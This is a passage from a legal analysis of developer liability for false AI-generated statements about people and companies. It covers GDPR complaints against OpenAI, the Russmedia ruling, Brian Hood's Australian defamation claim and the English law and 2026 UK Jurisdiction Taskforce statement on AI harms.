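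The duty makes more sense if it applies to answers, since those are what other people read and act on. On that view, the simplest remedy in both cases is for ChatGPT to reply that it has no reliable information. This would remove the false statement, require no further data about Holmen, and leave accurate information about Schrems available. noyb complained, among other things, that ChatGPT guessed Schrems's birthday instead of telling users that it lacked the data. It is less certain that such a reply would also satisfy Schrems's separate right to rectification, because ChatGPT would still not give the correct date.

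### Russmedia and the hosting defense

On December 2, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for developers to avoid these duties, where personal data are involved, by arguing that they only host or pass on other people's information. The case began in August 2018, when an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian website owned by Russmedia. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court ruled for Russmedia because it considered the company a mere host.

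The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a joint controller with the advertiser. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) explains that the judges relied on Russmedia publishing advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Russmedia's terms allowed it to copy, modify and distribute the advertisements and to pass them to partners. A controller must ensure that the data it publishes are lawful and accurate, and it cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid its duties under the GDPR.

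Prompt removal after a complaint was therefore not enough. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025), the operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. It must refuse to publish them unless the advertiser is the person described, the advertiser has that person's explicit consent, or another GDPR exception applies. Claims about someone's sex life are sensitive data even when they are false.

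The judges were interpreting the e-Commerce Directive, whose hosting rules are now in the Digital Services Act. The directive expressly excluded data protection from its scope, and Woods thinks it is unclear whether the Digital Services Act's different wording changes the result. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, expects the same reasoning to apply because the Digital Services Act operates "without prejudice" to the GDPR. This is the more natural reading, since a law that leaves the GDPR untouched can hardly provide an exemption from it. UK courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

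If a court agreed with the Berlin judges that the content of an AI Overview comes from other people's websites, Google might have a defense to a claim about reputation, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR if it was a controller. Google would struggle to deny being a controller, because Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in an advertisement that someone else had written, whereas Google's own system writes the overview.

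The duty to check before publication is harder to apply to chatbots. LexBlog cautions against overstating the judgment's value as a precedent. The duty also depended on the sensitivity of the data. The GDPR's list of sensitive data includes health, political opinions and sex life, but a separate article covers criminal convictions, so the ruling does not exactly fit a false claim that someone was convicted of murder. Russmedia could also ask advertisers to prove their identity, but a chatbot user is usually asking about somebody else, and checking the user's identity would not show whether the answer was true.

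A developer could instead have its system withhold claims about a named person's health or sex life unless a reliable source supported them and the law allowed their use. Refusing all such questions would be cheaper. Korpisaari expects platforms to respond to the judgment by blocking lawful but sensitive material more aggressively, and AI developers would have the same incentive.

### Two pending complaints and an annulled fine

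Neither of noyb's complaints has led to a decision. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. For OpenAI, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb tried to avoid Irish leadership of the Holmen case by directing the complaint against the American company OpenAI OpCo and arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly did sales work and made no real decisions about the model. But in June 2025 noyb recorded that the Irish commission had become the lead authority, and in late November 2026 it still listed the case as pending.

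Schrems has waited longer for a decision on his complaint about his birthday. The Austrian authority tried to settle the dispute in May 2024. The next month OpenAI answered his request for his data, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the authority concluded that Austria could not decide the case alone, and a complaint-handling unit in Ireland took it on in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. According to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, the case was still pending in late October 2026, two and a half years after it began.

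The Irish Data Protection Commission has been supervising AI in other ways. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews its work with companies from 2021 to 2025. Its observations on AI technologies have separate headings for topics including transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimization, but none for accuracy.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted faster. It temporarily restricted ChatGPT in 2023, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign, but this decision was later overturned. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described the fine as the first for generative AI under the GDPR. The Garante's findings concerned an unreported data breach, the lack of an identified legal basis for training, poor transparency, missing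 age checks and OpenAI's failure to carry out an earlier information campaign. They did not include inaccuracy, although noyb says this was one of the regulator's concerns when it imposed the 2023 restriction.

In Tribunale di Roma (2026), a Rome court annulled the fine on March 18 because the Garante no longer had the power to impose it. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so each country's authority could investigate. The Irish commission recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on February 15, 2024, while the Italian case was under way. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that a pending case must move to the lead authority unless there is already a final decision.

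According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European authority had published a final enforcement decision on ChatGPT's launch period. The court's reasoning may be procedurally right, since it avoids two authorities deciding the same case. But it also allowed a company to move a case away from the regulator pursuing it by establishing itself elsewhere before the decision.

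### Accuracy for people but not companies

On paper, the GDPR rewards accuracy more directly than defamation law does. Schrems can complain about a wrong birthday even though it doesn't harm his reputation. Holmen can complain about a story even if nobody else had read it, although he would have to show some damage, such as distress, to receive compensation. A developer therefore has a reason to reduce all its errors about people, including trivial or flattering ones, and to keep evidence of what it did.

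In practice the incentive has been weak. No regulator has fined a developer for a false answer, so the possible fine of 4 percent of turnover adds little to the expected cost of giving one. OpenAI's offers to block a name or filter future training data cost the company little, and in the Dutch case a response that included such an offer ended the matter. Unless the Irish commission requires more, developers can handle inaccuracy one complaint at a time. If it decided that developers must make their models indicate when they have no reliable information about someone, developers would have a reason to change the system for everyone.

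The GDPR does not protect information about companies as such. Wolf River Electric could not have relied on it over the invented lawsuit, nor could the Munich publishers over the accusation of fraud, but a chief executive whom the same answer named as a fraudster could have. A developer concerned only with this law would therefore have reason to check what its system writes about people, but not what it writes about their businesses.

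## Brian Hood's claim and Australian defamation law

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT answers that falsely said he had a criminal record, two years before noyb complained about ChatGPT's story of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Hood never filed the claim, and no Australian court appears to have ruled on defamation by an AI system since. The law he would have relied on is harsh for developers in principle, because it doesn't require proof of fault, and the protections that most Australian parliaments have recently given online companies don't seem to cover text that a company's own system writes. But a claimant must show serious harm and pay for a lawsuit, and Hood decided that his claim was not worth the cost.

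### From whistleblower to convicted briber

Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered in 2005 that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported the bribery, and nearly a decade of criminal proceedings followed. The Supreme Court of Victoria praised his courage (Wilding, 2024).

ChatGPT reversed Hood's role in the scandal. Its answers described him as having pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe a foreign official and gone to prison, according to Burykin (2023), in *A Victorian mayor is suing ChatGPT for defamation*. Hood told The Courier, a Victorian newspaper, that the answers put his sentence at 30 months. They ran to five or six paragraphs, some of them entirely correct about names, dates and places. News reports about the scandal would have mentioned Hood alongside charges and guilty pleas, which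 may be why the model attributed the crimes to him.

Hood had become mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, in November 2022. Members of the public told him about the answers, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). Unlike Holmen, he therefore knew other people had read the accusation.

On March 21, 2023, Hood sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the formal letter that comes before a defamation claim in most of Australia. He told The Courier that it had been hard even to work out which company to address. By his account, OpenAI ignored the letter at first, then replied aggressively after several reminders, relying on a "tiny disclaimer" on its website. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT so that the newer version described his role correctly and the older one returned an error message when someone asked about his past. Users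 later found that ChatGPT would not produce his name at all.

By February 2024 Hood had dropped the claim. A trial would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars, and OpenAI's changes had reduced the damages he could expect. Wilding adds that Hood would have had to pursue an American company and prove that enough people had read the answers to justify a large award. His media campaign had also repaired some of the damage to his reputation, which left less harm to compensate. Hood said he would gladly have brought a test case if cost had not been a factor.

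### Publication in Voller and Defteros

Each Australian state and territory has its own defamation statute, mostly following a shared model. The statutes leave judges to decide who counts as a publisher, and judges have defined the term broadly. *Social Media and Defamation Law* (Applegarth, 2023), a lecture by Justice Peter Applegarth of the Supreme Court of Queensland, explains that defamation is a tort of strict liability. Anyone who voluntarily takes part in communicating defamatory words is therefore liable unless a defense applies, even if they did not know what the words were. In Georgia, Judge Cason rejected Walters' main argument because it would have made OpenAI liable however careful it had been, which would not be an objection in Australia.

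In *Fairfax Media Publications v. Voller* (2021), the High Court, Australia's highest court, considered defamatory comments that readers had left on the public Facebook pages of several media companies. A majority held that the companies were publishers of the comments because they had set up the pages and posted stories there for people to discuss. Any voluntary contribution to the publication was enough, however small. Two judges dissented.

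A passive part in the process is not enough, however. Applegarth gives the example of a postal worker who delivers a defamatory letter. In *Google v. Defteros* (2022), a majority of the High Court held that a search engine that links to a defamatory webpage is not a publisher of that page. Two judges in the majority reasoned that Google had only helped people reach the page and had neither encouraged anyone to write it nor provided a forum for it. The others emphasized that nothing about the link had enticed anyone to click on it.

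The ruling did not cover the words in the search results themselves. In *Google v. Duffy* (2017), a South Australian court had found that a search engine can be liable for defamatory text it takes from a website and displays.

The developer of a chatbot contributes far more than the media companies did in Voller, since it builds the model, invites questions and delivers the words the user reads. Defteros would help a developer only when the false statement was on someone else's page. When an AI Overview contains the accusation, Google's position resembles its position in Duffy but is weaker, because no other website wrote the text. Google might even be responsible for a page the overview cites, if a court thought that repeating an accusation beside a link enticed people to click.

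Publication still requires a reader other than the person defamed. If no one but Hood had asked ChatGPT about him, he would have had no claim.

### Exemptions for storage and search

Voller exposed anyone who ran a Facebook page to liability for other people's comments. In response, most states and territories agreed on new protections for "digital intermediaries". New South Wales' *Defamation Act 2005 No 77* (2005) now includes these protections. It defines a digital intermediary as a person, "other than an author, originator or poster", who provides or administers the online service that publishes the material.

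Section 10C exempts services that temporarily copy data, transmit it or store it for users. The exemption applies even if the company knows the material is defamatory. But the company must prove that it only provided these services and did not initiate the publication, choose who received it, encourage the poster, or edit or promote the content.

If a user emailed ChatGPT's account of Hood to a friend, section 10C would probably exempt the email provider. It would not exempt OpenAI, because a chatbot's main function is to produce text, and storing users' conversations is only part of what OpenAI does. For the same reason, Google cannot use section 10C for an AI Overview. A separate federal law shields some Australian hosts and internet providers, but according to Clayton Utz's *Internet intermediary liability for defamatory third-party content in Australia*, the attorneys-general announced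 in 2023 that the federal government would exclude defamation from it.

Section 10D, which exempts search engines, looks more promising for Google. It covers search results if the company only provided an automated process for users to generate them, as well as the pages the results link to. Here too, the company's knowledge is irrelevant. Results that someone has paid to promote are not exempt.

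The difficulty for Google is that a search result, as defined, must be "limited to identifying a webpage" by its title, a hyperlink, an extract or an image. An overview containing generated text that described Hood as a convicted briber would do more than identify a page. Since the exemption applies to particular results rather than to the company, Google could be exempt for the links on a page and liable for the overview above them.

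An overview containing only a sentence copied from a newspaper and a link to the article might qualify as a search result. A paraphrase probably would not, because it is not an extract from the webpage. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine under the Act's broad definition, but only the parts of its answers that merely identify pages could be search results.

Google's best argument is that an overview is automatic and that the user starts the process by typing a query. The Legislative Assembly of the Northern Territory's *Explanatory Statement Defamation Legislation Amendment Bill 2025* (2025), which explains the same model provisions, could support this argument. The statement justifies the search exemption partly on the ground that the user's query, not the search engine, prompts the publication.

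But the same document describes search results as a way to reach third-party content in which the search engine generally has no interest. It also excludes defamatory autocomplete suggestions from the exemption, although these are also automatic responses to what the user types. Google's suggestion "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" would therefore not be exempt, and it is hard to see why an overview that spells out the accusation should be. Simon Newcomb, a partner at the law firm Clayton Utz, told Information Age that the protections for search engines and platforms would not apply to a hallucination.

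A judge must normally decide before trial whether an exemption applies, so if someone sues over an AI Overview, a ruling on this wording could come fairly early in the case.

### Whether a developer is an originator

Social networks, review sites and people who run online forums do more than store or index material, so they need a different protection. Section 31A gives them a defense that depends on how they handle complaints. The defendant must prove that it was a digital intermediary and that, when the material was published, it offered an easily accessible way to complain, such as an email address or a web form.

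If the claimant made a written complaint, the defendant must also prove that someone took reasonable steps to remove or block the material, if any were available, no later than seven days after the complaint. The complaint only has to name the claimant, identify the material and where to find it, and make clear that the claimant considers it defamatory. If nobody complains, the defendant does not have to remove anything. The claimant can defeat the defense only by proving that the defendant acted out of malice in setting up or providing the service.

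This defense would suit developers, because they could leave false answers alone until someone objected. Whether they can use it depends largely on the meaning of "originator", which the Act does not define. According to the explanatory statement, the term is meant to include "any person who plays a role in creating the content". Its examples are people who edit a video together before one of them posts it, and someone who edits and endorses a statement that another person drafted. A developer that trains a model and adjusts how it answers questions seems to play a role in creating those answers.

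Australian legal scholarship now includes the argument that a system that writes its own text is more like an originator than a passive conduit. If so, developers would also lose the older defense of innocent dissemination, in section 32 of the Act, which protects booksellers, librarians and other distributors. O'Brien Solicitors, an Australian law firm, suggests that this defense may be relevant when a platform did not know about the defamatory content. But the defendant must also show that it was not the author, originator or first distributor, and that it could not exercise editorial control before publication. A developer that filters its system's answers would struggle to meet the last condition.

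The best contrary reading starts with the fact that no one at OpenAI wrote or approved the sentence about Hood. On this reading, an originator works on particular content, as the video editors do, while a developer only builds a general tool. The user prompts the answer, and the material comes from other people's writing. OpenAI provides the online service, which the Act defines broadly enough to include a chatbot. Section 31A also does not state that a third party must have posted the material.

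That reading is possible, but it fits the purpose of the reforms poorly. Bar News (2024), the journal of the New South Wales Bar Association, describes the defense as one for material "posted by a third party", and the explanatory statement describes it similarly. The reading would also often leave nobody to sue, which is the gap that worried the Munich judges. The Act defines a poster as someone who uses the service to communicate the material to other people, and someone who asks ChatGPT about Brian Hood does not do that.

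The contrary reading is stronger when the user supplies the accusation and asks the chatbot to turn it into a letter. Even then, the developer and the user might both be originators, because the explanatory statement allows for more than one.

Deployers have a better claim to the defense. If a local newspaper put OpenAI's model on its website and the chatbot called Hood a criminal, the newspaper would have provided the service but not built the system that wrote the words. But if the newspaper had chosen the documents the chatbot drew on, or told it how to describe local politicians, a court might decide that the newspaper had helped create the answer.

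### Complaints about answers that change

Parliaments wrote the seven-day procedure for posts that stay in one place until someone removes them. An answer in a private chat has no public address, but a court might accept the prompt and a screenshot from the claimant instead. The harder problem is that each new answer to another user is a separate publication. A developer could argue that the victim has to complain again every time the accusation reappears in different words, and on that argument the developer might never lose the defense. A court could avoid this by holding that reasonable steps include some effort to block new versions, much like the filter Volokh proposes for American law.

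Still, the deadline would put more pressure on developers than they are used to. If the defense had existed in 2023 and covered OpenAI, ignoring Hood's letter for more than a week would probably have forfeited it.

Developers that cannot use section 31A will still hear about most claims before they reach court. The New South Wales Act requires anyone who wants to sue for defamation to first send a concerns notice, which must set out the accusations and the serious harm they have caused or are likely to cause. The claimant must then normally wait 28 days before suing, during which the developer can offer to make amends. This involves paying the claimant's expenses and either correcting the statement or, for online material, blocking it. If the claimant rejects a reasonable offer, the developer may have a defense.

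Notice may help to prove actual malice in Starbuck's case, but an Australian claimant does not have to prove what the developer knew. In Australia, notice gives the developer a chance to fix the problem and avoid a lawsuit, so a quick correction is valuable even to a company that is already liable.

### Serious harm and who can sue

Under section 10A, the claimant must prove that the publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. A judge decides this, often before trial, and can dismiss the case if the evidence is insufficient.

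This requirement is probably a developer's best protection in Australia, since most chatbot answers reach only one person. But the Act sets no minimum number of readers, so one answer could be enough if it led to someone losing their job. Hood could point to several members of the public who had seen the accusation, and a false report of a bribery conviction could clearly harm a mayor. He would have had trouble showing how many others had read it and what they thought of him afterwards, especially since the people who contacted him may have doubted the story.

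Taking care is not a defense to strict liability, so OpenAI's disclaimer could not have helped it the way its warnings did in Georgia. OpenAI could still have argued that readers who had seen the disclaimer were less likely to believe the accusation, so it did less harm.

Harm from an AI Overview should be easier to prove, because Google shows overviews to people who only wanted to search. In 2025 the *Sydney Morning Herald* published an illustrated story about Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old who disappeared in 1970. Google's AI summary then named the illustrator as her alleged murderer, according to UTS (2026). Google quickly corrected the mistake, but anyone who searched for the illustrator's name before then might have seen the accusation. A claimant would still need evidence that people did.

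Most companies cannot sue for defamation. A for-profit company has a claim only if it has fewer than ten employees, is not associated with another corporation, and can show serious financial loss. The Munich publishers could not have sued, because they are a parent company and its subsidiary. Newcomb suggests that consumer law, which prohibits misleading statements in trade, could be more useful against inaccurate overviews.

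The law limits what successful claimants can recover. Courts in New South Wales cannot award punitive damages. The Act also caps damages for harm to reputation and feelings, and reserves the maximum for the most serious cases. The cap was A$421,000 in 2020 and is adjusted each year for wages. Courts can award aggravated damages and compensation for financial losses on top of this.

### Where the reforms apply

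The law firm Thomson Geer reports that the new protections took effect in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory on July 1, 2024. Victoria followed on September 11, according to Leder, Austin and colleagues. Tasmania's *Defamation Amendment Act 2025* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025. The Northern Territory also legislated in 2025, and Queensland's parliament passed its version that December (Queensland Government's *Crisafulli Government delivers defamation reform to protect victims, community groups, and media* (2025)).

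South Australia has adopted only part of the reforms. Since December 15, 2025, its courts have been able to order online services to block defamatory material, even when the services are not parties to the case. But the state adopted neither the exemptions nor the complaints defense, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Partial Progress*, so a search engine's liability there still depends on judge-made law. HWL Ebsworth does not list Western Australia among the places that have legislated the full reforms. In 2024, Western Australia still had neither the serious harm requirement nor compulsory concerns notices, according to Black Bay Lawyers.

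These differences could decide a case about ordinary search results. A court in New South Wales applies the law of the part of Australia most closely connected with the harm, which will often be where the claimant lives. Google could therefore be exempt for a defamatory extract about someone in Sydney but not for one about someone in Adelaide. The differences matter much less for generated answers, because the exemptions probably do not cover them anywhere.

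In June 2026, Newcomb still discussed an Australian claim over an AI Overview as a possibility. The law firm Ashurst reports that the attorneys-general have agreed to review the reforms in 2027, so parliaments may clarify the legal position of AI developers before a court does.

### What Australian law rewards

Strict liability should give developers a strong reason to make their systems more accurate, because being as accurate as the rest of the industry is not a defense. Grounding answers about crime and dishonesty in sources would be especially worthwhile, since those accusations are the most likely to cause serious harm.

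So far, false answers have cost developers too little to create much pressure for accuracy. After OpenAI corrected what ChatGPT wrote about Hood, he had little reason to risk the expense of a trial. As under the GDPR, a developer could reasonably decide to wait for complaints and correct errors one person at a time. Defamation law also gives developers almost no reason to check what their systems write about large businesses, because it restricts when companies can sue.

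The search exemption creates a much clearer incentive to show people what a source wrote. In the states that have adopted it, Google is protected if it shows an extract from a webpage and links to it, but probably strictly liable if it rewrites the same claim as its own. Showing extracts makes invented accusations less likely. But the exemption gives Google no incentive to check whether the source is right, because it applies even when Google knows the extract is false.

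## England and Wales: the 2026 legal statement on AI harms

As in Australia, a claimant under English defamation law must prove serious harm but need not prove fault. No English court appears to have applied this law to a chatbot, and in July 2026 Tedone still considered it unsettled who, if anyone, publishes an AI-generated statement. The most detailed guidance is the legal statement on liability for AI harms that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce released that month. The statement is influential but does not bind judges.

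In mid-2025 Paul Tweed, a Belfast libel lawyer, was preparing a group action against OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon. He had 25 to 30 clients and thought it "very likely" that he would sue within six months, according to Legal IT Insider's *High profile libel lawyer prepares group action against tech giants*. No defamation claim appears to have followed, though one might have produced a ruling by now. Tweed was still considering "appropriate jurisdictions and funding" when he spoke to Irish Legal News for *Paul Tweed building case against tech companies over defamatory AI chatbots*. He also told The Journal, an Irish news site, that he intended to bring a group action in Ireland, focusing first on screen addiction. An Irish case would not settle English law, and Ireland has no ruling of its own. A barrister quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Law inadequate to AI challenges, DSBA webinar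 hears* said that lawyers would have to wait for the higher courts.

In the nearest pending English case, Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, is suing SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, because Grok users generated sexualized images of her. Her claim relies on privacy and data protection law, and she alleges that Grok's design and training made the images possible. SpaceXSI argues that sensible viewers would recognize the images as fictitious and that it did not determine what users typed, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Asato replies that the company rewrote users' requests to add its own details. A developer accused of libel could also blame the user's prompt, but that argument would be weaker in a case like Walters, because Riehl asked for a summary and never asked ChatGPT to accuse anyone of embezzlement.

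### The Taskforce's authority

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce promotes the use of English law for new technology. It is supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil division of the Court of Appeal. Six barristers wrote the statement, which the Taskforce published on July 7, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

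English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out. A judge hearing the first chatbot case will therefore probably read the 2026 statement closely, but it may settle less. The Taskforce gave judges a definite answer that cryptoassets can be property, whereas on defamation it mostly lists facts for them to consider.

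The statement covers unintended harm. It leaves out data protection, so it does not address what someone in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's position could do under the UK GDPR. It does cover false statements to customers, and a business may be liable for them if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf.

### Who counts as a publisher

An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The Taskforce concludes that, for the same reason, a company is not responsible for its AI system the way an employer is responsible for an employee. A claimant has to show that the company took part in the publication through its own conduct.

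The Taskforce's draft distinguished between primary and secondary publishers, but its final test is whether a company participated in or authorized the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, a company is more likely to meet this test if it manually reviews the output before publication, or if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business.

Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* describes liability for "robo-journalism", where a news website publishes AI-written articles, as seemingly straightforward. AI Overviews are probably similar, since Google chose to show generated summaries to people who had only typed a search. ChatGPT is harder to classify because OpenAI sends each answer to one user. But in English law telling one other person is enough for publication, and OpenAI builds and runs the system and delivers every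 answer, so a court would need a good reason to find that it had not taken part in publication. Flascher (2023) suggested that the company controlling or hosting such a service could be liable.

The Taskforce also considered companies further back in the supply chain. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists the participants it identified, including data providers, developers of general-purpose models, application developers and hosts. OpenAI develops both the model and the application for ChatGPT, but when a local newspaper uses OpenAI's model to write its stories, OpenAI may only have licensed the model.

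*New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) says that a model developer may be a publisher if it has enough practical ability to prevent further publication. Suppose a newspaper's AI system, built on a developer's model, falsely reports that a councillor committed fraud, and she complains to the developer. If the newspaper's requests all pass through the developer's servers, the developer can filter statements about her or suspend the newspaper's account. It can do neither if the newspaper runs a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers. Since the power to prevent further publication matters only after a first one, this kind of liability will usually begin with a complaint.

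In *Byrne v. Deane* (1937), someone had posted a mocking verse about a member on the wall of a golf club. The Court of Appeal held that the club's owners had published the verse by leaving it there, although the claim failed because the words were not defamatory. One judge thought the answer might be different if removing the words took great trouble and expense. A language model falls somewhere between these two situations, since it is easy to block one sentence but hard to block every rewording of it.

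### The search-engine rulings

The best English precedent for a developer is *Metropolitan International Schools v. Designtechnica* (2009). A seller of distance-learning courses sued the operator of an online forum where people had criticized its courses, and sued Google over a search snippet suggesting that the courses were a scam. Mr. Justice Eady held that Google was not a publisher of the snippet, because its search engine produced it automatically and Google did not control what users searched for or what other people wrote on the web.

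Eady reached the same conclusion about the period after the claimant complained. Google could block particular web addresses, but the words might still appear on another page. He would not treat Google as having accepted responsibility while it was trying to block the addresses. This part of the ruling would especially help a developer whose model keeps rewording an accusation.

The Court of Appeal was less favourable to Google in *Tamiz v. Google* (2013). Payam Tamiz complained about comments on a blog that used Google's Blogger service. The court compared Google to the owners of the golf club. Google had supplied the blogging tools and could remove what people wrote, so it might have become a publisher by leaving the comments up too long after his complaint. Tamiz still lost, because few people were likely to have read the comments between his complaint and their removal.

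*Tamiz* is the better guide to generated text, but even that ruling may be too lenient. In both cases somebody else had written the words, and the school could sue the forum, while Tamiz could in theory sue the commenters. Eady also relied on Google's lack of control over what others put on the web, whereas a developer trains the model that writes the answer and can filter the answer before anyone sees it. As with Google in 2009, though, no employee reads the words first. English judges have generally required a company that merely helps to be knowingly involved in publishing the particular words before they count it as a publisher, though Australia's High Court demanded much less in *Voller*. If an English judge saw a chatbot as a tool that helps users find information, its developer might therefore avoid liability until someone complained.

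### Serious harm

Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is not defamatory unless its publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. In *Lachaux v. Independent Print* (2019), the Supreme Court held that serious harm depends on the statement's actual effect and not just on how damaging the words sound. Bruno Lachaux had sued newspapers that reported his former wife's allegations of abuse. The trial judge could infer serious harm from how grave the allegations were, how many people had read them, and how likely it was that some of those readers knew Lachaux or would meet him later, without testimony from readers that they now thought less of him.

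A chatbot has no circulation figure to support that kind of inference, and the victim may not know that an answer exists. The victim can't prove publication by asking the chatbot about themselves, because someone else must have read the answer. Addleshaw Goddard's *Generative AI* mentions that private due diligence providers might pass on a false answer. Even one reader could be enough if a bank then rejects the victim's loan application because of the answer.

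A business must show serious financial loss, which is a demanding test, but English law does not exclude companies for having too many employees, as Australian law does. Wolf River Electric could rely on its cancelled $150,000 contract. An English court would want evidence from the Munich publishers that the false accusation of a scam had cost them a substantial sum.

Once a claimant proves publication and serious harm, liability is strict, as in Australia. The online reputation firm Digitalis describes the company behind a service like ChatGPT as arguably both author and publisher. The law also presumes that a defamatory statement is false, so a developer that is sued must prove it true or rely on one of the specific defenses.

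### Defenses for other people's words

Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 protects a defendant that was not the statement's author, editor or publisher, took reasonable care, and had no reason to believe it was contributing to a defamatory statement. "Publisher" here means a business that issues material to the public, which is narrower than its meaning in the rest of defamation law. An author is the statement's "originator". OpenAI could argue that no human originated the sentence about Walters, so it has no author. Walters could reply that the sentence originated in OpenAI's own system and that issuing answers to the public is OpenAI's business.

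The 1996 Act also makes an exception for companies that only operate a system by which a statement is "retrieved, copied, distributed or made available". These words describe handling an existing statement, as a search engine or an email service does, but not writing one. Even if the exception covered OpenAI, the company would still have to show that it had no reason to believe it was contributing to a libel, and it knows that ChatGPT sometimes invents accusations. A court might require knowledge of the particular accusation, but the section does not make that clear.

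Section 5 of the 2013 Act protects a website operator that did not post the statement itself. A claimant who can identify the poster has to sue that person. Otherwise, the claimant may send the operator a complaint, and the operator keeps its defense by following a set procedure. It normally has 48 hours to contact the poster, who has about five days to reply. If the poster does not reply, the operator must take the statement down.

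When ChatGPT answers a question, it is hard to identify a poster. If OpenAI is the poster, it has no section 5 defense. If the user is the poster, the person to sue would be Riehl, who neither wrote nor wanted the accusation. If there is no poster, OpenAI has nobody to contact. The regulations require an operator that has no means of reaching the poster to remove the statement within 48 hours, but they assume that the statement has a location on a website, which a private answer does not. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that the Taskforce finds it unclear how section 5 and the 1996 defense apply to AI. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) concludes that companies operating AI do not have the same protection as mere hosts of user content.

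Under section 10 of the 2013 Act, a court can hear a claim against someone other than the author, editor or commercial publisher only if it is not reasonably practicable to sue one of those three. If the local newspaper prints a false story that a model wrote, the councillor can sue the newspaper, so section 10 might protect the company that only licensed the model. The developer's practical power over the newspaper would then matter much less. But when ChatGPT invents an accusation in a private session, there is no newspaper to sue, so section 10 would give OpenAI little help even if a court decided that OpenAI was neither author nor commercial publisher.

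The UK also kept the EU's old protection for hosts when it left the EU. Under the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002, a host does not have to pay damages for unlawful information until it knows about the information. The rule covers only information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning the user, so a developer has the same difficulty relying on it as on Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. The rule better fits the company that stores the newspaper's website, because the newspaper is its customer and supplied the article.

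Some of the other defenses available to journalists depend on what a person believed. Section 4 of the 2013 Act protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the defendant reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. A developer can hardly have held that belief about a sentence nobody had read. According to Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters, several common defenses will not be available for statements generated wholly by AI without human review. The defense of truth does not depend on anyone's belief, but it does not cover false statements that an AI hallucinates.

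### Walters in an English court

Walters would probably have lost in England too, mainly because he would have struggled to show serious harm. Only Riehl received ChatGPT's answer, he checked it within an hour and a half, and Walters admitted that it had not harmed him. After *Lachaux*, the gravity of an embezzlement accusation would not make up for this. Future harm was also unlikely, since neither man could reproduce the answer the next day. OpenAI would not have won by showing that it was not at fault, and it could not have proved that Walters embezzled money. The judge would not have needed to decide whether he was a public figure.

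In Georgia, Riehl's doubts helped decide whether the answer stated facts about Walters at all. An English judge would instead give the words the single meaning that an ordinary reasonable reader would take from them. Riehl's friendship with Walters and his copy of the real complaint would not normally change that meaning, but they would be good evidence that the answer did little damage.

OpenAI's warnings could still have affected the meaning, because English courts assume that readers read the whole text. In *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995), two soap opera actors sued over pictures of their faces on other people's bodies in pornographic poses. They lost because the article explained that the pictures were fakes, although many people would have looked only at the pictures and headline. This rule favours publishers more than the German rule on front pages does.

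But the article in *Charleston* corrected the exact impression the pictures gave. A general warning about possible mistakes does not do that, and ChatGPT's later answers contradicted its more specific warning about the link. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin sensibly advise businesses to tell users that a chatbot is AI-powered and may produce hallucinations. In England, though, a general warning will probably do more to reduce the harm than to change the meaning of what the chatbot said.

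The result could easily have been different if Riehl had published the story on AmmoLand.com. Walters could then have sued Riehl for repeating the libel. English courts can also hold the first publisher responsible for harm from a repetition it should have foreseen. OpenAI knows that journalists use ChatGPT, so it might have been liable for some of the damage to Walters's reputation among AmmoLand's readers.

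### The government and the Online Safety Act

Parliament could decide who is responsible for AI-generated libel, but the government has shown little interest in changing the law. A parliamentary question in March 2026 concerned the "ultimate authorship" of defamatory comments by autonomous bots, and what ministers had discussed with Ofcom, the communications regulator. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, did not identify an author in the March 19 reply, but pointed to existing defamation and data protection law and said the government would monitor how the common law develops. That leaves the question to judges, who cannot decide it until someone sues.

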